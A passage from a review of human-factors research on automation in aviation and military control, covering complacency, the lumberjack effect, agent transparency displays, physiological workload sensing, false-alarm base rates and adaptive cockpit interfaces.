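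Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) asked people to do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants noticed failures well with either system. This is the main laboratory evidence for complacency, which De Boer and Dekker later tested as an explanation of pilots' surprises.

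Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with advice from a computer, which then failed. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had switched from working problems out to watching a machine do it. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

A later experiment on weapon release fits the same pattern. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), participants reacted faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the decision to fire to the pilot than when the computer did everything. The paper therefore recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release. This argument is based on performance and doesn't depend on the ethical case for human control.

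### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments gave conflicting results about how much automation was too much, so Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They expected more automation to help in routine use but do more harm when it failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to NASA lecture slides, the harm is worst the first time the automation fails.

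The 18 experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision. To compare them, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of the machine in each experiment by degree of automation and then by result, treating two versions as tied unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount. A correlation of +1 between the two rankings means that the result rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no consistent trend.

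| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, although the one for workload was only marginally statistically significant. They measure how consistent each trend was, not how large, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

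Onnasch and colleagues also looked at the six experiments that compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also chooses the action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people are most vulnerable once the machine starts choosing for them, because making the choice keeps them familiar with the situation.

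The evidence for the second figure is thin, although the conclusion is plausible and designers often repeat it. According to the meta-analysis's table of results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey helped run both. Two strongly negative results from one research group justify testing the idea further, but they do not establish a general boundary.

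### Do professionals fall as hard?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology thought this made the results a poor guide for control rooms and cockpits. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they picked out the four experiments with other participants. Only one of these had measured performance after a breakdown. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on any measure.

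Another of the four studies, by Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), gave airline pilots advice about icing. The pilots did better with more automation when the advice was right, but Onnasch and colleagues cite the same study as an example of automation making performance worse when it is wrong. So there was very little evidence from professionals, and it was mixed.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear operators carried out test procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, both by hand and with the help of a computer system at three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews handled a failure.

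The reply came from the researchers behind the meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The failure was a valve that did not close. The system that helped the operators kept working, so nobody had to manage without it.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were.
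- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance to set against performance in a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. A machine that helps people deal with a fault may well help more when it does more, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when that help disappears or is wrong. It was wrong for the Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam, whose autothrottle acted on a false height reading. The objection about ratings is weaker, since people can feel out of touch and still perform well.

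In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and maintained that designers should not apply the lumberjack effect to complex work. The nuclear experiment does not refute the effect, but the experiment's critics accept that there is too little evidence from professionals to confirm it.

*Impact of Automation*, a study of railway signalling by Balfe and colleagues, found that workload fell as automation rose, even when traffic was disrupted, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the automation kept working during the disruptions, so this study also leaves open how operators cope when it fails. To settle that question, an experiment would have to let trained operators come to rely on the automation and then make it fail.

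Even a confirmed lumberjack effect would not mean that less automation is always better. More automation helps during routine operation and does harm only when it fails, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it fails and how serious those failures are.

### What the machine should show

If more automation makes people lose track of what a machine is doing, a designer can try to compensate by showing them more. This is called transparency because users can see into the machine. Engineers also use the word in the opposite sense, for automation that works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that Boeing deliberately made MCAS transparent in this second sense.

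The most widely tested scheme for seeing into a machine comes from Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, based it on the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. It sorts what a machine can tell its user into three levels:

1. what it is doing now, including its goals and plans;
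2. why, including the constraints it has taken into account;
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

Chen's group tried this on a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the display. Its first level showed the robot's location, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. The third added its predictions, such as when it would arrive and what resources it would have used. A fourth version also marked how uncertain the information was. Participants used all four versions while watching for threats.

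When the display included predictions, people were better at saying what the robot would do next and trusted it most. They also understood its reasons better than when the display gave the reasons without the predictions. Chen's scheme does not obviously explain this, since showing the reasons, its second level, is supposed to provide that understanding. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further gain, and workload stayed about the same. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in understanding and about 10 per cent of the variation in trust.

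### Choosing a plan to defend a base

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants, unlike those with the supply robot, had to make decisions using an agent's advice. Each participant directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles defending a base, a task closer to planning a military mission. For every mission, a software agent proposed two plans, marking one as its first choice, and the participant selected one.

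Participants completed eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it had not allowed for outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been correct 62.5 per cent of the time, and had to work out when to overrule the agent to do better.

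The least transparent display showed only the basic plan. The next added the agent's reasoning, and the most transparent also showed the agent's predictions and their uncertainty.

| Measure | Effect of greater transparency |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Participants accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones |
| Speed | They took no longer to decide |
| Workload | No increase, either in their own ratings or in objective measures |

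The improvement in rejecting bad plans matters most, because an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would have raised acceptance of good and bad plans alike. In this task, participants could check the agent's reasons. If the agent had chosen a plan for its speed and the commander cared more about stealth, a participant who saw the reason could spot the mistake.

Mercado and colleagues designed the task so that the operator always had the information the machine lacked. Explanations will help less when operators have no independent knowledge to check them against. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, an explanation might only have made the mistaken classification more convincing.

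Similar experiments produced consistent results for accuracy but for little else. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared five of them for Australia's defence research agency. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty. In the supply-robot experiment, other information raised trust but information about uncertainty did not. Participants found the display more usable with this information in the base-defence task, but less usable with it in a follow-up.

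More information can also make performance worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a software agent suggested route changes, giving no reasons, some reasons or more detailed ones. In a comparison, Bhaskara found that explaining the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but further detail sometimes reduced it.

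Part of the disagreement may come from the displays. Skraaning and colleagues point out that different experiments put different information at the same level of Chen's scheme, and that even single displays were inconsistent. Two experiments described as tests of the second level may therefore have tested different things. This criticism does not undermine the gains in accuracy, but it means designers cannot yet use the scheme to decide which item to put on a screen.

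### Seventeen experiments compared

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research on safety-critical work. From 1,575 papers they kept 17, the oldest from 2014. They sorted the experiments by what the person had to do.

| The person's job | Experiments | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
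|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in most; speed varied | One experiment, mixed result | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower; higher in one |
| Only watch | 6 | Almost no data | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence for transparency is therefore strongest where people must use the information. None of the experiments found that it made decisions less accurate. The results for speed were mixed. Among the experiments on proposals, decisions were faster in two, slower in one and no different in one. Speed matters more in air defence than in planning. Chen's group cites an experiment with an automated target classifier in which showing sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved classification and trust, but people took longer and reported more workload.

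Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the task, typically students. Four used people with relevant experience, but two of those used car drivers. The other two used nuclear operators and airline pilots. Each experiment had between 10 and 176 participants.

Skraaning and Jamieson, who also doubt the lumberjack effect, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the improved display showed its activity next to each component. The operators responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more problems and reported less workload. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages told operators why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

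The third experiment did not repeat this success. An automated agent ran whole procedures during a plant start-up, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators with those screens noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less of its information, perhaps because they were watching the agent instead.

The kind of automation and the position of the information changed together, so the experiment does not show which caused the result. If it was position, designers can fix the problem by moving the information onto the display that operators already use. If it was the agent's independence, the finding is more worrying for uncrewed aircraft, which will act over long periods while a pilot supervises them alongside other tasks.

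More recently, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, which shows that experiments with trained operators are feasible. The navigators tested displays for an autonomous collision-avoidance system. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues examined whether operators should choose how much to see. Greater transparency again made people more accurate in using the automation, but letting them choose the level was no better than fixing it.

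Chen's second level assumes that the machine's reasons can be extracted and displayed, but a neural network may not have reasons in a form that people can follow. Most of these experiments avoided this difficulty with machine learning. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) consider it still partly unsolved how much to automate with AI and what the consequences are for people. They argue that AI worsens the old problems without changing their nature. Their paper offers a framework for designing displays but no experiment.

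### Telling people how the machine errs

Explaining each decision can improve a user's mental model of the machine, and so can telling the user in advance what kind of mistake it tends to make, as the Army began to do with Patriot crews after 2003. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this second approach with a system that searches for naval mines.

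Seventy people from a Canadian university looked at sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. In some blocks of images, the system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers set it to make more false alarms or more misses, while keeping its overall accuracy the same. The last two rows of the table come from their figures.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
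|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Correct overall | 83% | 83% |
| Chance of a mine when the system draws a box | 87% | 79% |
| Chance of a mine when it draws nothing | 20% | 12% |

A user who understood this would doubt the boxes a little more at the second setting and worry less about images without boxes. Before each block, the researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use, how many false alarms to expect, and whether the system would find more or fewer mines. They told the other half none of this.

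The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the system was set to do so. The informed participants kept to much the same standard at both settings and trusted the system more, but they were not significantly better at finding mines. Averaged over both groups, people were right 81 per cent of the time with one setting and 82 per cent with the other. They were right 84 per cent of the time when working alone after practice.

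The person and the machine together did no better than either did alone. Standard signal-detection theory predicts a better result, with the pair right about 90 per cent of the time, if their mistakes were independent and the person gave each box exactly the weight it deserved. In practice, both probably struggled with some of the same images, which would lower that figure.

Knocton and colleagues recommend telling users about false alarms, because it raises trust and makes reliance more appropriate. The steadier judgements partly support this, since the proportion of images with mines never changed. The extra trust is harder to interpret, because the system was equally accurate for both groups and the results do not show which group's trust better matched that accuracy. The participants were also beginners who received no feedback during the main blocks. A trained sonar operator might recognise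 many false alarms on sight and make better use of the warning.

An average error rate is also the same for every image, so the user can't use it to decide which box to doubt. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested a more specific kind of warning on instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions with advice from an automated system. Pilots who saw the system's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

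## Interfaces that measure the operator's mental state

The displays in the transparency experiments carried information from the machine to the person. Cognitive interfaces also carry information from the person to the machine. They use the operator's actions, or signals such as eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity, to estimate what the operator intends or how busy or tired they are. They then change the displays, the alerts or the division of work, an approach researchers call adaptive automation.

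### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The US Air Force began work on a "Pilot's Associate" for fighters in the early 1980s. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) counts more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries that later used the approach. One was the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million project for a two-seat attack helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explains how the system inferred what the crew was trying to do.

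Before take-off, the system received the mission plan as a network of tasks. In flight, it compared the plan with the crew's actions and the sensor data. If someone on the ground fires a rifle at the helicopter, the sensors cannot detect it, but the crew swerves, swings the weapons round and starts talking on the radio. The system matches these actions to a template for contact with the enemy and marks that task as active, although it was not in the plan. It then rearranges the displays for the new task, for example by zooming the map in on the area around the threat and replacing navigation symbols with threat symbols.

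The inference could be wrong, so the designers let the crew see and correct it. Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel displayed the inferred mission phase and the most important current task of the pilot, the copilot and the computer. Pressing a button replaced the inference with the pilot's own choice. The designers had noticed that human crews spend up to a third of their time telling each other what they are doing and intend to do, and the buttons let the crew and the computer share a little of the same information.

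Four crews of two tested the system in a simulator in 1998. Each crew flew four realistic missions, two with the associate and two with the same advanced sensors and automation but no associate. Average workload on NASA's standard questionnaire was 46 points with the associate and 57 without. The pilots rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. They said the system usually recognised contact with the enemy, but sometimes did so when they meant to fly past the threat. They could have switched off any of the display changes, but all eight pilots left them on.

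These results show that pilots will accept a machine that sometimes misreads them, at least when its mistakes are visible and easy to correct, but they are the ratings of only eight people. The simulator version inferred intent for just one task, contact with the enemy. For lack of time and money, it also left out the function that would have moved tasks between the crew and the computer, which was probably the function most likely to surprise a pilot.

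Pilots know what they are trying to do, so they can check at a glance whether a system has inferred their intention correctly. Newer interfaces estimate conditions such as overload and fatigue, which pilots may not recognise in themselves.

### Sensing, estimation and adaptation

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020) describe an interface that measures the operator's mental state as part of a feedback loop that regulates workload.

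These interfaces first collect data from sensors. An eye tracker records where a person looks, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Electrodes on the chest record the heartbeat, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, that each signal has a different use. Eye and brain signals change within a fraction of a second, so they can track what a person notices. Heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance change more slowly and mostly reflect general effort or arousal. The signals also fail for different reasons. Blinks and muscle movements contaminate EEG, for instance, and pupils respond to light as well as to effort. Combining several sensors therefore makes estimates of the operator's state more reliable.

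The next stage turns the signals into an estimate. Planke and colleagues calculated two measures. Theta waves (4 to 7 cycles a second) tend to strengthen towards the front of the head as mental work increases, and alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles) tend to weaken at the back, so they divided one by the other:

*EEG index* = *theta power at the front and centre* ÷ *alpha power at the back*

Their other measure, visual entropy, describes how unpredictably the eyes move between parts of a display:

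*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the person was last looking at item *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that they look at item *y* next. The entropy is 0 for someone who scans four instruments in a fixed order, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, for someone who moves from each instrument to any of the other three at random. Planke and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the operator is too busy to keep up a regular scan.

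A model then uses these measures to estimate the operator's workload, fatigue or attention. Engineers usually train the model by machine learning, on recordings for which they know the task's difficulty or the operator's performance. The system compares the estimate with both an upper and a lower limit, because people with too little to do also become less alert.

If the estimate goes outside the limits, the system adapts, for example by postponing a task, simplifying a display, changing the form of an alert or taking over some of the work. This changes the operator's workload, and the cycle begins again. Most experiments measure people's mental state but do not change anything in response.

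### Load on an operator of several drones

Planke and colleagues tested the sensing and estimation stages on five aerospace students, who directed a group of simulated drones searching for wildfires. The mission had three ten-minute phases. The students began with three drones and had more than six in the later phases. Their average rating of their own workload rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 5.9 and then 7.8, while their rating of their situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0.

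The EEG index rose significantly from each phase to the next. Visual entropy distinguished the first phase from the other two but not those two from each other. The researchers also kept a running count of neglected maintenance tasks, such as drones low on fuel, as an objective sign of overload.

| Physiological measure | Average correlation with neglected tasks |
|---|---|
| EEG index | 0.63 |
| Visual entropy | 0.65 |
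| Both, weighted equally | 0.73 |

Combining the sensors helped a little. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.73 with neglected tasks, so it accounts for about half of the variation in them.

The experiment's design makes even this figure hard to interpret. The phases always came in order of difficulty, so anything that rose steadily over the half-hour, including fatigue, would correlate with the workload. The students also rested for five minutes before and after the mission. Their EEG index should have dropped in the second rest, but it stayed close to its level in the mission's middle phase. Planke and colleagues suggest that they did not enforce the rest strictly enough. The index may instead have partly tracked time. Mixing the order of the phases would separate the two explanations.

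### Whether a pilot has taken in an alert

In *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) tried to use brain signals to detect whether a pilot had taken in a specific alert or radio message, rather than to measure the pilot's general mental load.

Twenty-four aircrew, most of them military pilots, first sat at a desk and listened to tones, counting the rare ones of one pitch and ignoring the common ones of another. The brain responds differently to a sound that matters, and a program learned to recognise this difference in each person. The participants then flew a simulated business jet alone for about 17 minutes while receiving instructions from a controller and alerts about faults, ending with an engine fire. The program classified the brain's response to each event as more like that to a counted tone or an ignored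 one. The researchers analysed data from 21 participants because the program could not reliably distinguish the other three's responses to the two kinds of tone, partly owing to recording faults.

The researchers used the results to improve a computer model of the pilot. The basic model assumed that pilots take in every message and respond correctly within 25 seconds, and it matched what the pilots did in 72 per cent of 210 events. A model that also used the brain signals matched in 87 per cent of them.

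This looks like a large gain, but the scoring produced most or all of it. The brain signals could affect the score only in the 58 events that the basic model had got wrong, where the pilot responded incorrectly or not at all. If the signal in such an event resembled the response to an ignored tone, the improved model counted the failure as explained. It explained 30 of the 58 in this way. Tossing a coin for each event would have explained about 29. (The article at one point credits the basic model with 162 correct events, but 72 per cent of 210 is about 152, which also fits the 58 failures.)

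This experiment does not show that brain signals can identify missed alerts in a cockpit. A fairer test would also count how often the signals suggested that a pilot had missed a message when the pilot then acted on it. The idea remains attractive because a system that detected an unheard alert could repeat it as a vibration or a light.

### Airline pilots, fighter pilots and differences between people

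In *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (2026), the broadest recent comparison of sensors, Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues fitted 14 airline pilots with eight kinds of measuring equipment in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots corrected deviations in altitude while setting headings they heard over the headset. In the easiest version, they set each heading as they heard it. In the hardest, they set the heading from three commands earlier, so they had to keep updating a list in memory. The task had four levels of difficulty, which form six pairs, and a useful measure should differ between the two levels in every pair.

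| Measure | Pairs of difficulty levels it separated |
|---|---|
| Pilots' own workload ratings | 6 of 6 |
| Oxygen-depleted blood at the left front of the brain, measured with infrared light | 5 of 6 |
| Heart rate | 4 of 6 |
| Theta waves at the front of the head | 3 of 6 |
| Alpha waves towards the back of the head | None |
| Eye movements between instruments | None |

The pilots' own ratings did best, although a system cannot keep asking for them in flight. Eye movements and alpha waves, which resemble two ingredients of Planke's measures, did not work at all here. Hamann and colleagues think the eye movements depended on the instructions, which directed the pilots to the same few instruments at every level. A measure that works for one task may therefore be useless for another. The results are also averages over five-minute blocks, whereas an interface meant to help during an emergency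 has to produce an estimate in seconds.

Results from fighter pilots were much less encouraging. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which 14 experienced F-16 pilots flew a realistic simulated mission. They reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but brain waves, heart rate and skin conductance together explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The researchers put this down partly to large differences between the pilots and to the ways experienced pilots manage their own workload. The levels of difficulty were also fairly similar, and the sensors might have done better had the levels differed more.

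*Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training*, published in July 2026, reports that trainees already varied widely in how hard they found the same flying tasks and in how their bodies responded. One pilot's resting heart rate may match another's under strain, so a single threshold for everyone will miss some people and raise constant alarms about others. Calibrating the system for each pilot reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a person's EEG also changes from day to day. Klaproth and colleagues thought their system might need new training data before each flight.

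These differences can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. Researchers often divide their recordings at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts then contain moments from the same flight, so the detector can score well by learning what was peculiar to that pilot on that day. Midwood warns that such detectors may fail on new flights and asks researchers to test them on people and sessions left out of the training. Some detectors have passed a test of this kind. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* (2026) cites one that was 82.6 per cent accurate on pilots it had not been trained on, though in simulated flight.

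### From the laboratory to the cockpit

Another 2026 review, *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues), concluded that nobody yet has a working system for monitoring fatigue in pilots in service. Most of what researchers know about fatigue comes from simple laboratory tasks, such as watching a clock hand for an occasional skipped step. The changes in brain waves that accompany fatigue in these tasks also accompany stress, drowsiness and heavy workload. A detector could therefore report fatigue in a pilot who is wide awake and very busy, and the two conditions may need different responses.

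In aircraft, head movements, vibration and electrical equipment disturb EEG, while sunlight and high acceleration interfere with infrared measurements of blood in the brain. Planke's students wore electrodes designed to need little gel, but the researchers had to use gel anyway to get a clear signal. Klaproth and colleagues suggest building dry electrodes into a helmet lining or headset. According to *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, a review from August 2026, use in real flight is still limited. Training is an easier place to start because a wrong adjustment spoils only an exercise. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) describes one such attempt, which uses EEG.

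The fatigue review describes a technique relevant to mode awareness. If two parts of a display flicker at slightly different rates, the brain produces a matching rhythm for each, and the rhythm is stronger for the part the person is attending to. The flicker can be almost too faint to see. A cockpit could flicker the speed display at one rate and the flight mode annunciator at another, then check whether the pilot was attending to the mode label. The eye tracker in the Boeing 747 experiment could not show whether pilots who looked at an unexpected label had taken it in. The flicker technique might have shown that, but not whether they knew what the label meant.

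### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can be fairly accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a system judges every ten seconds whether a pilot is overloaded, and the pilot is overloaded in 5 per cent of these time windows. If the system flags 85 per cent of the overloaded windows (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90 per cent of the others (its specificity), about 69 per cent of its alarms will be false.

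In 10,000 windows, about 28 hours of flying, the pilot is overloaded in 500. The detector flags 425 of these, but it also flags 10 per cent of the other 9,500, which makes 950 false alarms. Only 31 per cent of its 1,375 alarms are therefore correct. The detector classifies 90 per cent of all windows correctly, which is less than the 95 per cent it would get right by never raising an alarm.

Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold or by waiting for confirmation from later windows.

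| Rule for raising an alarm | Overloaded windows caught | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive window | 85% | 34 | 31% |
| One positive window, with a higher threshold | 60% | 7 | 61% |
| Two positive windows in a row | 72% | 3 | 79% |
| Three positive windows in a row | 61% | 0.3 | 97% |
| Any two of the last three windows | 94% | 10 | 64% |

The higher threshold in the table raises specificity to 98 per cent. If the scores for overloaded windows and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity drops to about 60 per cent, so the detector misses about 40 per cent of overloaded windows instead of 15 per cent.

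Requiring three positive windows in a row to confirm an overload delays the alarm by 20 seconds and misses any overload that ends sooner. The Asiana crew at San Francisco was little more than half a minute from the runway when it descended through 500 feet, so such a delay could use up most of the time available for help.

The figures for confirmation are also optimistic because they assume that errors in successive windows are independent. In practice, a loose electrode or a naturally fast heartbeat will affect many windows in a row. If half of all false positives are followed by another, requiring two consecutive positives gives 17 false alarms an hour instead of three, and only 43 per cent of all alarms are correct.

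The reliability of an overload alarm depends as much on how often overload occurs as on the detector. In the A320 experiment, the hardest task filled a quarter of the blocks. If overload were present 25 per cent of the time, the original detector's alarms would be right 74 per cent of the time. A detector that performs well in such an experiment can therefore produce many false alarms in ordinary cruise, where overload is rarer. One possible remedy is to combine the sensor readings with information about the flight and give an alarm more weight when the pilot has several urgent tasks at once.

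The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Delaying a routine message by half a minute does little harm, but taking a task away from a pilot who is coping well can do a lot.

### FARSIGHT

Aurora Flight Sciences, a subsidiary of Boeing, is developing an interface called FARSIGHT for people who supervise several uncrewed aircraft from the ground or from another aircraft. According to the company's *Going farther with manned unmanned teaming* (2025), FARSIGHT adjusts the timing and content of information based on how urgent it is and how much the operator can take in at that moment. The project builds on the company's earlier work using eye trackers and heart-rate monitors to estimate pilots' workload, fatigue and situation awareness.

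Aurora, the developer of FARSIGHT, says the interface can let one pilot supervise a larger team of aircraft without losing performance. The company has tested it in a virtual-reality chair and in a desktop simulation, but its account includes no number of participants, error rates or comparison with an ordinary display. There is also a risk that the system will misjudge a message's urgency and hold it back, in which case the operator will not know that there was anything to ask about.

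### When the interface itself causes the surprise

An adaptive interface is designed to act without an immediate command from its user, which is one of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise. Pilots would also find it hard to form a mental model of the interface, because its behaviour depends on their own pulse or brain waves, which they cannot see. A pilot who learns that the map removes navigation symbols in certain circumstances still has to predict when the system's measurements will trigger the change. The changes would come mostly when the pilot is busiest, and so least able to work out what has happened.

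An alert about overload may also add to the pilot's stress, as Midwood points out, and the sensors may then register that stress as more overload. If the system takes over a task and its workload estimate falls, it may hand the task back and start the cycle again. Separate thresholds for giving and withdrawing help would steady the system, but the help would stay in place longer than the pilot needs it.

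The usual reply is that adaptation should be visible, gradual and reversible. Sekkati and colleagues recommend that the system always show operators when it has changed something and why, and that it report how uncertain its estimate of their state is. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate already did part of this with its four buttons, and pilots rated its behaviour as almost always predictable. But it adapted to tasks, which pilots could recognise, and its buttons displayed no estimate of the pilot's condition.

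Midwood's more detailed 2026 proposal for fighters centres on a "digital twin" of the pilot, a computer model of that individual that is continually updated from past recordings, current signals and the demands of the flight. The twin might forecast that the next series of tasks will overload the pilot, but it has no authority to act on the forecast. It passes the estimate, with a level of confidence, to a separate flight-management system that also has data on the state of the aircraft and the mission. That system recommends a response, and it may act by itself only within limits that the pilot's organisation has authorised and certified beforehand.

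The response depends on the strength of the evidence:

- On weak evidence, the system keeps watching or asks the pilot for confirmation.
- On moderate evidence, it simplifies less important information or postpones a task.
- On strong evidence of serious danger, it recommends handing over a task or enters a safety mode authorised in advance.

This accounts well for the likelihood of false alarms, because the actions that would do the most harm if the estimate were wrong require the most evidence. Midwood also says the pilot should be able to tell at once whether the system is advising, waiting for consent or acting in an emergency.

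An overloaded pilot lacks the time and attention to consent to a computer's actions, and an unconscious pilot cannot consent at all. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate therefore let its crew decide before a mission whether a routine report should always go to the copilot, whether the computer could prepare it for the copilot's approval, or whether the computer could send it without approval. Pilots can make such choices calmly on the ground, but they have to remember them in the air. The Patriot director who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 may have forgotten what an earlier choice of mode implied.

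Speech could make consent quicker. Dormoy, André and Pagani (2021), in *A human factors’ approach for multimodal collaboration with Cognitive Computing*, reviewed how an artificial assistant might work with an airliner's only pilot. The pilots they interviewed preferred to talk to it. The researchers propose that the assistant also detect emotion in the pilot's voice, as a human colleague would, and warn that a badly designed mix of speech and displays could itself overload the pilot. In a busy cockpit, the pilot would have to follow both the assistant and the radio.

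These safeguards are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Midwood predicts that gradual adaptation will work better than abrupt adaptation, except when there is no time for intermediate steps, but leaves this for others to test. The safeguards also add modes and messages. An experiment to test them would have to compare an adaptive interface with a good fixed one, include false alarms at a realistic rate, and measure automation surprises as well as workload.

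### Pilots' fear of medical consequences

Sensors that work well may still fail if pilots refuse to wear them. A pilot's career depends on medical fitness, and Midwood cites a survey in which US military pilots reported avoiding health care for fear of losing their flying status. Pilots who avoid doctors for that reason are unlikely to welcome a system that records their heart and brain activity on every flight.

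*To assure aviation safety*, a 2026 study of fatigue detection, reports that pilots find it hard to judge how tired they are and that some hide it, so relying on self-reports is not a solution. This strengthens the case for sensors, but it also explains the resistance to them, since they would reveal fatigue that some pilots now hide.

Midwood proposes keeping data used to help pilots in flight separate from medical and personnel records, with fixed rules on who may see the data and how long anyone may keep them. Pilots should also be able to contest what the system infers, because many inferences will be wrong. At the error rates in the example above, more than two-thirds of the overload alarms in a pilot's file would be false, and a medical examiner who did not know the base rate could easily take them for a pattern. Any promise to keep the records separate would be harder to keep after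 an accident, since investigators would have good reason to want the recordings.

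## Trials of people and machines planning and flying missions together

Most experiments on automation, displays and sensors measured one person at a time. On a mission, several people and machines have to pass information to one another at the right moment. Some researchers therefore score the whole team, for example by the targets it photographs or the share of its plans that would work.

### Calling a play

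A person can share a mission with software by naming the task and letting the software fill in the details. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a control station that works this way. One operator uses it to direct uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats guarding a simulated military base. The operator calls a "play", a named task such as watching a point from the air, much as a sports team calls a practised move.

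Suppose a chat message reports an unidentified boat near the base:

1. The operator right-clicks the boat's position on a map. A menu lists only the plays that suit that place, and the operator picks air surveillance.
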